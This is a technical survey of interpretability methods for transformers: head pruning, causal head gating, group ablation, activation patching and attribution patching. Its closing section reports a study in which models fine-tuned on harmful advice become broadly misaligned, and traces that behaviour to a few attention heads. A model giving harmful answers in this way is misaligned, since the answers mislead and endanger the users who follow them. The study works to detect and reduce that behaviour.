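Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, got rid of far more heads by letting the model adapt. They multiplied the output of each head $i$ by a gate $g_i$, which is the same for every sentence, and trained the gates with a penalty on the number that stay open. A plain count changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. They therefore made each gate random during training, drawn from a distribution between 0 and 1 that can also give exactly 0 or exactly 1. The parameter $\phi_i$ controls the distribution, and the training objective is

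$$L(\theta,\phi)=L_{\text{translation}}(\theta,\phi)+\lambda\sum_i\big(1-P(g_i=0\mid\phi_i)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The sum is the expected number of open gates, which changes smoothly with $\phi$. A larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. By the end of training, nearly every gate was almost always open or almost always closed, so Voita and colleagues could fix it at 1 or 0.

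They started from a trained English-to-Russian model with 48 encoder heads, in 6 layers of 8. They froze the decoder's weights so that it couldn't learn to do what the pruned heads had done, and trained the encoder together with the gates. On text from a standard translation benchmark, the model scored within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with only 10 of the 48 heads. On film subtitles, keeping only 4 heads lowered the score by 0.25 BLEU.

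Most of the surviving heads had recognisable functions. Voita and colleagues called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads connected words in a grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject, more accurately than a rule that always picks the most common distance between such words. One head in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. The subtitle model still had heads for all these functions with 17 heads left.

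With fewer heads, some functions moved to the heads that remained. Positional heads, for example, also began to track grammatical relations. The figures of 10 and 4 are therefore the number of heads a retrained encoder can work with, and the original may have used more heads for the same functions. Retraining also helps explain why Voita and colleagues could remove 79% of the encoder heads, while Michel and colleagues reached a limit of about 20% for their whole translation model. The two groups also used different models and removed different kinds of heads.

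Voita and colleagues then added gates to all 144 heads in both halves of the model. On the subtitles, the model scored 32.27 BLEU with 28 heads left, compared with 32.4 with all its heads. A model trained from scratch with the same 28 heads in the same layers reached only 31.84. On the benchmark text, a pruned model with 26 heads scored 28.90, and its counterpart trained from scratch scored 28.41. The differences are small, and the pruned models may have benefited from their extra training, but the results suggest that heads the finished model can lose helped it during training.

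Baan and colleagues used the same gates on their summarisation model and removed 34 of 64 heads. ROUGE-1 barely changed (38.76 to 38.67), while ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, fell from 17.13 to 16.66. All the heads that focused on relative positions were kept, although removing any one of them alone had made no significant difference.

One explanation for such surpluses is that models have more heads than features to track. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of attention with $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features in the data. In that model, about $H-F$ heads could be removed without a significant loss, leaving roughly one per feature. This result is hard to apply to a real language model, where nobody knows $F$ and one head can serve several functions.

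### Induction heads and function-vector heads

The 2019 experiments used translation models, BERT and a summariser. Later studies of text generators like GPT-2 often test which heads a particular ability depends on. One such ability is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that in-context learning comes mainly from induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. In small models with two or three layers and no MLPs, induction heads appeared during training at the same time as in-context learning improved. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower the model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, since a model that uses context well should predict later tokens better. Removing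 induction heads reduced this difference.

Removing most other heads seemed to increase how much better the models predicted the 500th token than the 50th. This needn't mean that the models became better at using context, because the difference also grows if an ablation harms prediction of the 50th token more than prediction of the 500th. Olsson and colleagues also used pattern-preserving ablation in these models, so their measurements leave out any effect of an ablation on where later heads attend.

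A rival explanation is based on function vectors. Given a prompt such as "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", some heads produce a vector that represents the task "give the opposite". Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models, from Pythia 70M to Llama 2 7B.

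They identified induction heads by attention. They gave each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens again, and measured how much attention a head paid to the token that should come next. They identified function-vector heads by their effect on the answer:

1. They averaged the head's output $\bar a^t$ over prompts with ten correct examples of task $t$.
2. They made corrupted prompts $\tilde p$ by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task.
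3. They inserted the average output into a run on a corrupted prompt and measured how much the model's score for the correct answer $y$ increased:

$$S_{FV}(a)=f(\tilde p\mid a:=\bar a^{t})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Yin and Steinhardt then took the top 2% of heads by each score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But in most models, the typical function-vector head still ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa, so removing the strongest induction heads could also remove some of the function-vector mechanism.

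To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, the researchers removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, then did the reverse. They used mean ablation to remove between 1% and 20% of all heads and compared the results with random removals. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt, and used other tasks to find the function-vector heads.

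Removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, but in models with more than one billion parameters, this difference largely disappeared when the top function-vector heads stayed in place. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop when the top induction heads stayed in place. The gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of heads grew with model size, and in the 70-million-parameter model the effects were similar.

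Yin and Steinhardt got a different result with the older measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap was smaller in larger models. So induction heads still help a large model predict later tokens in ordinary text, even though it can solve the tasks without them.

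The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt selected these heads for improving answers to prompts with examples, then tested how much worse such answers became without them. They selected induction heads for where they attend in random text, which is less closely related to the test. Selecting heads on different tasks from those used in the test reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ablating a head that scored highly on both measures also doesn't show which function mattered, because it removes everything the head does.

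Induction heads may matter more during training than afterwards. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads first had high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They suggest that induction might help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. One could test this by removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still develop.

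### Sorting heads into three roles

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, propose a method that needs neither a hypothesis about what a head does nor specially paired prompts. It gives every head a gate $G_{l,h}$ between 0 and 1, as Voita and colleagues did, but freezes all the model's weights so that the remaining heads can't learn new functions. The gates minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{l,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

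where $y$ is the correct text after prompt $x$. The function $\sigma^{-1}(G)=\ln\frac{G}{1-G}$, which they cap at extreme values, increases with $G$.

The method first fits the gates with $\lambda=0$, then fits them twice more from the same starting point. The second term pushes the gates open when $\lambda$ is positive, giving $G^+$, and closed when $\lambda$ is negative, giving $G^-$. A gate that changes between these two fits belongs to a head with little effect on the task.

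| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1-G^+$ | Performance improves |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ | Little change |

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With a cutoff score of 0.5 or higher, about 63% of heads were irrelevant to a set of syntax tasks and 65% to commonsense questions. For mathematical problems, only 39% were irrelevant and 53% were facilitating.

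Repeating each fit with ten random seeds often changed the heads' roles. On the syntax tasks, only 0.7–1.5% of a model's heads were facilitating in every fit, but 68–73% were facilitating in at least one. The roles were more stable in mathematics, where 18–38% of heads were facilitating in every fit. Across all tasks, 84% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one fit.

A likely reason is that several sets of heads are each good enough for the task. If either of two heads would do, a fit that penalises open gates can keep one and close the other, and which one it keeps is down to chance. A head can then look irrelevant in one fit and necessary in the next, although the model hasn't changed. Some of the variation could also come from imperfect optimisation. But when Nam and colleagues switched individual heads on and off with the other gates at their $G^+$ values, performance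 mostly changed as the roles predicted, so the scores describe real effects for those settings of the other gates.

Closing a head's gate is equivalent to zero ablation, which removes even the constant part of the head's output. Some facilitating heads might therefore matter for that constant part and contribute little information about the prompt.

A variant of the method fits gates that preserve one version of a task while destroying another. Nam and colleagues used Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and six word tasks, such as turning singular nouns into plurals. Each task had two versions, one with ten examples and one with an instruction and a single example. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on the sixth.

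When the gates suppressed instruction following, accuracy on plurals fell from 98% to 0% with instructions, but only from 98% to 92% with examples. When they suppressed learning from examples, accuracy fell to 0% with examples but also to 21% with instructions, so for plurals the separation worked well in only one direction. Still, the first result shows that heads necessary for one version of a task can be nearly dispensable for another.

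### Removing a whole group

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tests whether heads that seem dispensable on their own are also dispensable together. Wang first finds groups of heads from the weights alone. If the matrix $W$ describes what an earlier head writes to the residual stream, and $R$ what a later head reads from it, the strength of their connection is

$$C=\frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

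where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is high if the later head is sensitive to the directions in which the earlier one writes. Wang linked heads with unusually strong connections and used a standard algorithm to divide the resulting network into groups. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, one group of 30 contained the five heads with the strongest induction behaviour.

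To measure copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. The average loss was 12.61 in the first block and 0.21 in the second, so the repetition lowered it by 12.40. Wang then removed different parts of the group by mean ablation and compared each part with five random sets of heads that had the same number of heads in each layer as that part.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Gain destroyed | Random sets (median) | Random sets (maximum) |
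|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 heads | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| Group without the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Whole group | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

Induction heads use the previous-token head's output to find a match, yet removing that head alone destroyed only 1.9% of the gain. Removing the other 24 heads destroyed 13.5%, and one of the random sets destroyed more than that. Removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9%, nearly five times the sum of the separate effects, while no matched random set destroyed more than 3.5%. A researcher who saw only the separate results might well decide that neither the previous-token head nor the other 24 mattered much.

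This is strong evidence against inferring that a head is useless just because the model can lose it. Perhaps some of the 24 also mark positions with the previous token, so the model loses this information only when we ablate every head that does this. Later components might also compensate for a small ablation but not for a large one. We can't tell from the totals alone which of these happened.

Wang repeated the experiment on five other models. The "rest of group" column excludes any of the five strongest induction heads that belong to the group. The controls are random sets of heads, each as large as the whole group. One kind has the same number of heads in each layer as the group. In the other kind, the heads are chosen only from outside the group, regardless of layer.

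| Model | Group size | Five induction heads | Rest of group | Whole group | Control, matched by layer | Control, matched by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 | 60.8% | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 | 4.7% | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 | 3.6% | 102.0% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| Pythia 160M | 25 | 60.0% | 92.1% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
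| Pythia 2.8B | 443 | 41.3% | 96.9% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 32 | 63.7% | 100.5% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |

A value above 100% means the model predicted the second block worse than the first. In GPT-2 medium and large, removing the five strongest induction heads hardly affected copying. Wang attributes this to compensation by the rest of the group. A simpler possibility is that these models, which have 384 and 720 heads, have more than five induction heads, so plenty remain after five are removed.

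The evidence is clearest in GPT-2 small and medium, where the groups are fairly small and the controls did little damage. But even in GPT-2 small, the group does more than copy repeated sequences, because removing all of it also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51, equivalent to a drop of about 40% in the typical probability of the correct next token.

The controls are harder to interpret in some of the other models. The group in Pythia 2.8B contains 443 of 1,024 heads and more than half of the heads in 17 layers. A control matched by layer therefore has to include many of the group's own heads (222 here), so its 90.5% result is weak evidence about unrelated heads. In GPT-Neo, even a control using random heads from outside the group destroyed 63.5% of the gain, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as support.

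## Activation patching: swapping activations between two runs

Removing a group of heads can show that a behaviour depends on them, but not which information they supply. Activation patching helps narrow this down. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in a known way, then copies an activation from one run into the other. Much of what researchers know about the method comes from indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the name task Li and Janson used to compare ablations.

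### The procedure on the name task

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built the task from 15 sentence templates and random names, places and objects. In the earlier example, "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the natural mistake is "John" instead of "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

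To patch one head, a researcher needs a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens, so that the positions line up. One option is to replace the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The steps, with invented numbers, are:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the head's output at every position. The logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", is 3.5.
2. Run the corrupted prompt. The logit difference is −3.5.
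3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved one and let all later layers recompute. The logit difference is now −2.1.

The normalised score is

$$\frac{-2.1-(-3.5)}{3.5-(-3.5)}=\frac{1.4}{7}=0.2$$

so the head's clean output restores a fifth of the difference between the two runs. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and a full search repeats step 3 for each of them on many pairs of prompts.

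Wang and colleagues mostly corrupted the prompt differently, by replacing the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the office, Carol gave a book to". This prompt keeps the grammar but contains no information about John or Mary, so it removes the answer rather than reversing it as the first corruption does.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

A simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occur twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that together do roughly this, and sorted them into seven classes. In their notation, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting from zero.

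| Class | Heads | What they do on the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first, which also signals the repetition |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last position, attend to the second "John" and steer the name movers away from that name |
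| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last position, attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute mainly when the name movers are missing |

Patching also separated two signals that the S-inhibition heads pass on, which ablating the heads could not have done. Wang and colleagues suspected that one signal indicated which name to avoid and the other indicated where that name first occurred. They made prompts in which one or both signals were wrong, then inserted the heads' outputs from those prompts into clean runs. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 with the wrong name signal and to −0.99 with the wrong position signal. With both wrong it fell to −3.16, a lead for "John" about as large as the original lead for "Mary".

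To check the whole circuit, the researchers mean-ablated every head outside it, using averages from the random-name prompts. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's score, so a good score doesn't establish that a circuit contains everything the model uses. The researchers then removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, looking for sets that made the two results diverge. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps, but a targeted search found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. This shows that the model has other ways to do the task, which the 26 heads don't cover.

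The circuit also depends on the MLPs, which the researchers left intact in their main experiments. When they ablated every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

The account also predicted a mistake, which is better evidence that it is right. If the model rejects names that occur twice, a second mention of Mary should make it more likely to answer "John". Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model then ranked "John" above "Mary" on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. A first look at GPT-2 medium also found that only a few heads directly influenced the answer, but some of them attended to neither name, so the circuit may not carry over to larger models. The task is still used as a test case, for example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

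### Path patching: testing one connection

Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, which may reach the output by many routes. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues developed to find the circuit, measures what one component contributes through its connection to another. Suppose the question is whether S-inhibition head 8.6 affects the answer by changing the query of name mover 9.9, and so where that head attends. The test takes four runs:

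1. Run the random-name prompt and save the output of 8.6.
2. Run the clean prompt and save the outputs of all heads.
3. Run the clean prompt again with the output of 8.6 from step 1 and every other head frozen at its value from step 2. Record the query that 9.9 computes from this edited stream.
4. Run the clean prompt once more, replace only the query of 9.9 with the recorded one, and let everything after it recompute.

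If $q$ is the normal query and $\tilde q$ the recorded one, the effect of the connection is

$$LD\big(x\mid \text{do}(q=\tilde q)\big)-LD(x)$$

Head 8.6 produces its normal output in the last run, so any change in the logit difference must come from what head 9.9 received from it. The freeze in step 3 blocks routes through other heads, but the MLPs recompute, so the "connection" includes any route from 8.6 to 9.9 that passes only through MLPs.

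Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first took the final residual stream as the receiver and found the three name movers and the two negative name movers. They then took the name movers' queries as the receiver, found the four S-inhibition heads, and continued in the same way to the early layers. This let them describe how the heads affect one another, as well as which heads matter.

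### Restoring a clean activation or inserting a corrupted one

A researcher can patch in either direction. Restoring, which many papers call denoising, puts a clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how far this moves the model back toward the right answer. Inserting, or noising, puts a corrupted activation into the clean run and measures how far this moves the model away from the right answer. The two methods can give opposite results for the same component.

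Two heads, A and B, might each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A later component combines their outputs into the score for the right answer. The score may require both heads (AND, $A\times B$), require either one (OR, $\max(A,B)$), or be the average of the two outputs.

| | AND | OR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted run | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with clean A restored | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
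| Clean run with corrupted A inserted | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the answer needs both heads (AND), restoring A does nothing because B is still corrupted, while inserting a corrupted A destroys the answer. A search that only restores activations would therefore miss both heads. When either head is enough (OR), restoring A brings back the full answer, but a search that only inserts corrupted activations would miss both heads, because corrupting A does nothing while B is still clean. The two directions of patching agree when the heads' contributions add together.

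So inserting tests whether a component is necessary, and restoring tests whether it is sufficient. Both tests cover only the information that differs between the two prompts. Patching A and B together would have a full effect in every case in the table. But nobody can test every pair of heads in a large model, let alone every larger set.

Patching the S-inhibition heads has a large effect whether it inserts wrong signals or restores correct ones. Inserting wrong signals reversed the model's preference, as described above. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by changing the second mention of the subject and then restored all four heads, the normalised score was 1.04. Nearly all the information about which name occurs twice seems to pass through these heads, at least on prompts of this kind.

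### The choice of corruption and measure

Zhang and Nanda also showed how much a patching result can depend on details that many papers mention only in passing. Their main example was causal tracing, the version of patching with which Meng and colleagues studied factual recall in 2022. Causal tracing corrupts a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Eiffel Tower". It then restores clean MLP outputs at the subject's last token, several neighbouring layers at a time. Meng and colleagues found that restoring the early-to-middle layers had the largest effect, and proposed that the model recalls facts there. (Whether these are also the best weights to edit if one wants to change a fact is a separate question.)

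Zhang and Nanda repeated this in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring five layers at a time. There was a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise to the subject, but it almost vanished when they swapped the subject for another landmark. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with swapping, depending on how many layers they restored.

The results also depended on the measure. With swapping, the summed effects at the subject's last token were 4.33 times those at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 for probability and 0.77 for logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger summed effect only when noise was combined with logit difference.

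Restoring several layers at once also contributed. With noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak from restoring 3, 5 and 10 neighbouring layers together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects, respectively. The layers behaved partly like the AND in the toy example. The peak therefore reflects the combined effect of a group of layers and is little evidence about any single layer.

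Zhang and Nanda prefer swapping because the corrupted prompt is ordinary text, while noisy embeddings don't occur in training. The name task offers some evidence that noise disrupts more than the information it is meant to remove. On clean prompts, the name movers put 58% of their attention on the right name. After a swap, they attended just as strongly to the name that had become correct. Under noise, they split their attention, with 26% on one name and 21% on the other, and restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 49% of the logit difference. But noise doesn't always exaggerate effects, and swapping gave the sharper peaks on some arithmetic tasks in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

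The choice of which word to change affects which heads patching detects. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three name mover heads when they corrupted the second mention of the subject, but almost every variant of the method detected all three when they corrupted the first two names. Patching traces only the information that the corruption alters, so a head it misses under one corruption may still be essential to the task.

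Their tests also show why probability misses the negative name movers. After the swap, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could lower this by 0.03 at most, which barely exceeds the cutoff for detection. With three random names, the probability was 0.0005, and neither negative head was detectable using this measure. Logits have no lower limit, and the logit difference still revealed both heads.

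### Attribution patching: estimating every patch at once

Patching needs a separate run for every component. This is manageable for 144 heads, but Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP*. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass.

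Let $M$ be the measure, for example the logit difference, let $a$ be a component's activation in the original run, and let $a'$ be its activation in the other run. Attribution patching extends the slope at $a$ in a straight line to $a'$, as Michel and colleagues did when they ranked heads for pruning:

$$M(a')-M(a)\;\approx\;(a'-a)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a}$$

The two forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and the backward pass gives all the slopes. If $a'=0$ and $M$ is the loss, averaging the absolute value of this estimate over many texts gives each component's importance score.

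The estimate is inaccurate where the true response is strongly curved, as is common in attention. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and its attention weight on the first is $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $z$ is the difference between their scores. In the clean run $z=6$, so the weight is 0.998. Patching the query changes $z$ to 0 and the weight to 0.5, a fall of 0.498. But the slope at $z=6$ is only 0.0025, so the estimated fall is $6\times0.0025=0.015$. The method therefore underestimates the effect of patching the query by a factor of more than thirty.

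The approximation can also fail when a component's effects nearly cancel. If a component raises the measure by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, its total effect is 0.10. An approximation that overstates the reduction by 10% would estimate the total as $1.00-0.99=0.01$, a tenth of the true value.

Both failures can cause the estimate to underrate components that matter. This is more harmful than overrating unimportant ones, because a researcher can check the top of the ranking with real patching and discard the overrated components, but won't test those ranked near the bottom.

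### Three corrections

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, has a separate fix for each failure. For queries and keys, it computes the changed attention weights exactly and uses the slope only for what comes after them. In the example above, it would correctly estimate the fall of 0.498. Doing this for all the queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To reduce cancellation, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. An indirect effect that runs through the blocked layer can then no longer cancel the direct one.

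The researchers tested AtP\* on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. On a factual prompt in the largest model, the query and key fix removed most of the serious underestimates among attention components. The evidence is weaker for the second fix, which addresses cancellation between direct and indirect effects. For the three neurons it helped most, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total effect, indicating heavy cancellation in the first two, but the third had no direct effect to cancel. Cancellation also varied from prompt to prompt, so the fix helped less when they averaged over many prompts.

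In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) keep the attribution patching formula but replace the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. They treat some quantities as constants during the backward pass, such as the attention weights and the standard deviation in normalisation. They compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of name prompts. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation rose from 0.006 with attribution patching to 0.956 with RelP. RelP was also clearly more accurate on the residual stream, where Nanda had already noted that the linear estimate breaks down because the activations are large and normalisation is non-linear.

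The gains for attention outputs were smaller. One likely reason is that RelP holds attention weights constant, so it ignores a component's effect on where later heads attend. S-inhibition heads act mainly through this effect, so RelP could underestimate their importance. The query and key fix in AtP\* accounts for this effect, so the two methods are complementary.

The most recent of the three corrections comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They add the next term of the Taylor series, which accounts for how the slope itself changes. With $\delta=a'-a$ and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of $M$, the estimate is

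$$\delta^{\top}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta$$

It takes one more backward pass and never requires the full matrix $H$. When $\delta$ is large, the method can also divide the path from $a$ to $a'$ into several steps and apply the formula to each. The attention example shows why this can be necessary:

| Method | Estimated change in attention weight |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | −0.015 |
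| One second-order step | −0.059 |
| Five second-order steps | −0.488 |
| True change | −0.498 |

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the layers after the patched component. They measured curvature at single neurons and across the whole network, and found that the whole-network curvature was 2 to 66 times larger than the single-neuron curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. A correction based on the neuron's own curvature made the estimates far worse.

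They tested models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters on the name task, the task of completing a year, and factual recall. Their error measure takes the five components with the largest true effects and expresses the average error as a share of the range of true effects. A selection of their results:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
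| Llama 3.1 8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, years | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Pythia 410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

A single step lowered the error by 4% to 92% in 13 of 14 combinations of model and task. The exception was Pythia 410M on the name task, where it more than doubled the error because the change in activation was too large for one step.

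Estimates for factual recall remain inaccurate. Zhang and Wang also tried integrated gradients, which averages the slope at many points between $a$ and $a'$. Both this and the multi-step method should approach the true effect as the number of points grows. In Gemma 2 2B the two methods agreed closely, but their errors relative to the measured effects were 40.6% and 40.7%. The same happened in two other models. This suggests that the remaining error on facts doesn't come from curvature, and that more steps won't remove it.

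The correction can affect whether a researcher notices an individual head. In GPT-2 small, real patching ranked head 4.11, a previous-token head in the name circuit, seventh. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, and the correction moved it up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also compute a warning score, the size of the second-order term relative to the first-order estimate. In Pythia 410M, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it also flagged 40% of all components, mostly false alarms.

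### Patching one direction inside a component

A head or an MLP layer may carry several pieces of information at once, so researchers sometimes patch only one direction in its activation. Let $v$ be a vector of length 1, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the activations on prompts A and B. Patching from A into B along $v$ gives

$$a_B'=a_B+\big(v^{\top}a_A-v^{\top}a_B\big)\,v$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ keeps its value from B. Researchers can use gradient descent to search for the direction $v$ whose patch changes the output most in the intended way.

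Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that such a search can find a direction that works although the model doesn't use it. Consider an activation with two numbers, $(u,w)$, of which only $w$ affects the output. On prompt A the activation is $(1,0)$ and on prompt B it is $(-1,0)$. The first number tells the prompts apart but has no effect. The second could change the output, but it is 0 on both prompts. Now patch from A into B along $v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$:

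$$(-1,0)+\sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1)}{\sqrt2}=(0,1)$$

The patch turns the difference in $u$ between the prompts into a change in the output number $w$, from 0 to 1, a value that neither prompt produces. Copying the whole activation from A, $(1,0)$, would have left the output unchanged, so the patch makes it look, misleadingly, as if $v$ carries the difference between the prompts.

This can easily happen in MLP layers. They typically have four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the independent directions in their hidden activations have no effect on what the layer adds to the stream. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to encode the position of the names, although that layer contributes almost nothing to the name task. They found the same effect in factual recall. However, the search also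 found a direction for name position in the name task that further experiments supported. Makelov and colleagues think searching the residual stream is safer than searching inside an MLP.

On another reading of the toy example, the activations along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ both differ between the prompts and both affect the output, but their effects cancel exactly. Then $v$ does carry the information, and the patch only stops the effects from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this reading but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs of directions whose effects cancel so precisely.

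In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that most researchers would find intuitive and correct, and that the cases in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some force, because a direction can have a part with no effect on the output without being an illusion. If the activations were $(1,1)$ on A and $(-1,-1)$ on B, for example, $v$ would still have such a part, but the difference in $w$ would be real.

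To tell these two cases apart, the researcher can run a further patch that removes the inert part and patches only along $(0,1)$. The output still changes in the second case but not in the first. Copying the whole activation gives the same result here, but in a real model the whole activation also carries other information, which could mask the effect.

### Patching between a model and its fine-tuned version

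The two runs can also use the same prompt but come from two different models. This works when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because their heads then correspond one to one. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations, producing three models with emergent misalignment.

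They first looked for attention heads that move the original model towards misalignment. For each fine-tuned model, they averaged the difference in the residual stream between harmful and harmless answers to 50 prompts to get a direction associated with misalignment. They then patched one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far the residual stream at layer 23 turned towards that direction. Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, ranked in the top five of 368 for all three fine-tuned models.

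Next they reversed the patch. While a fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. A separate language model judged whether the answers were misaligned.

| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With the top five heads patched | With random heads patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
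| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, and the last column averages ten such sets. The answers remained as coherent as before. These results are good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the behaviour, especially for finance and sports. For the medical model, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage over random heads ran from 1.7 to 20.2 percentage points. All these rates come from only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

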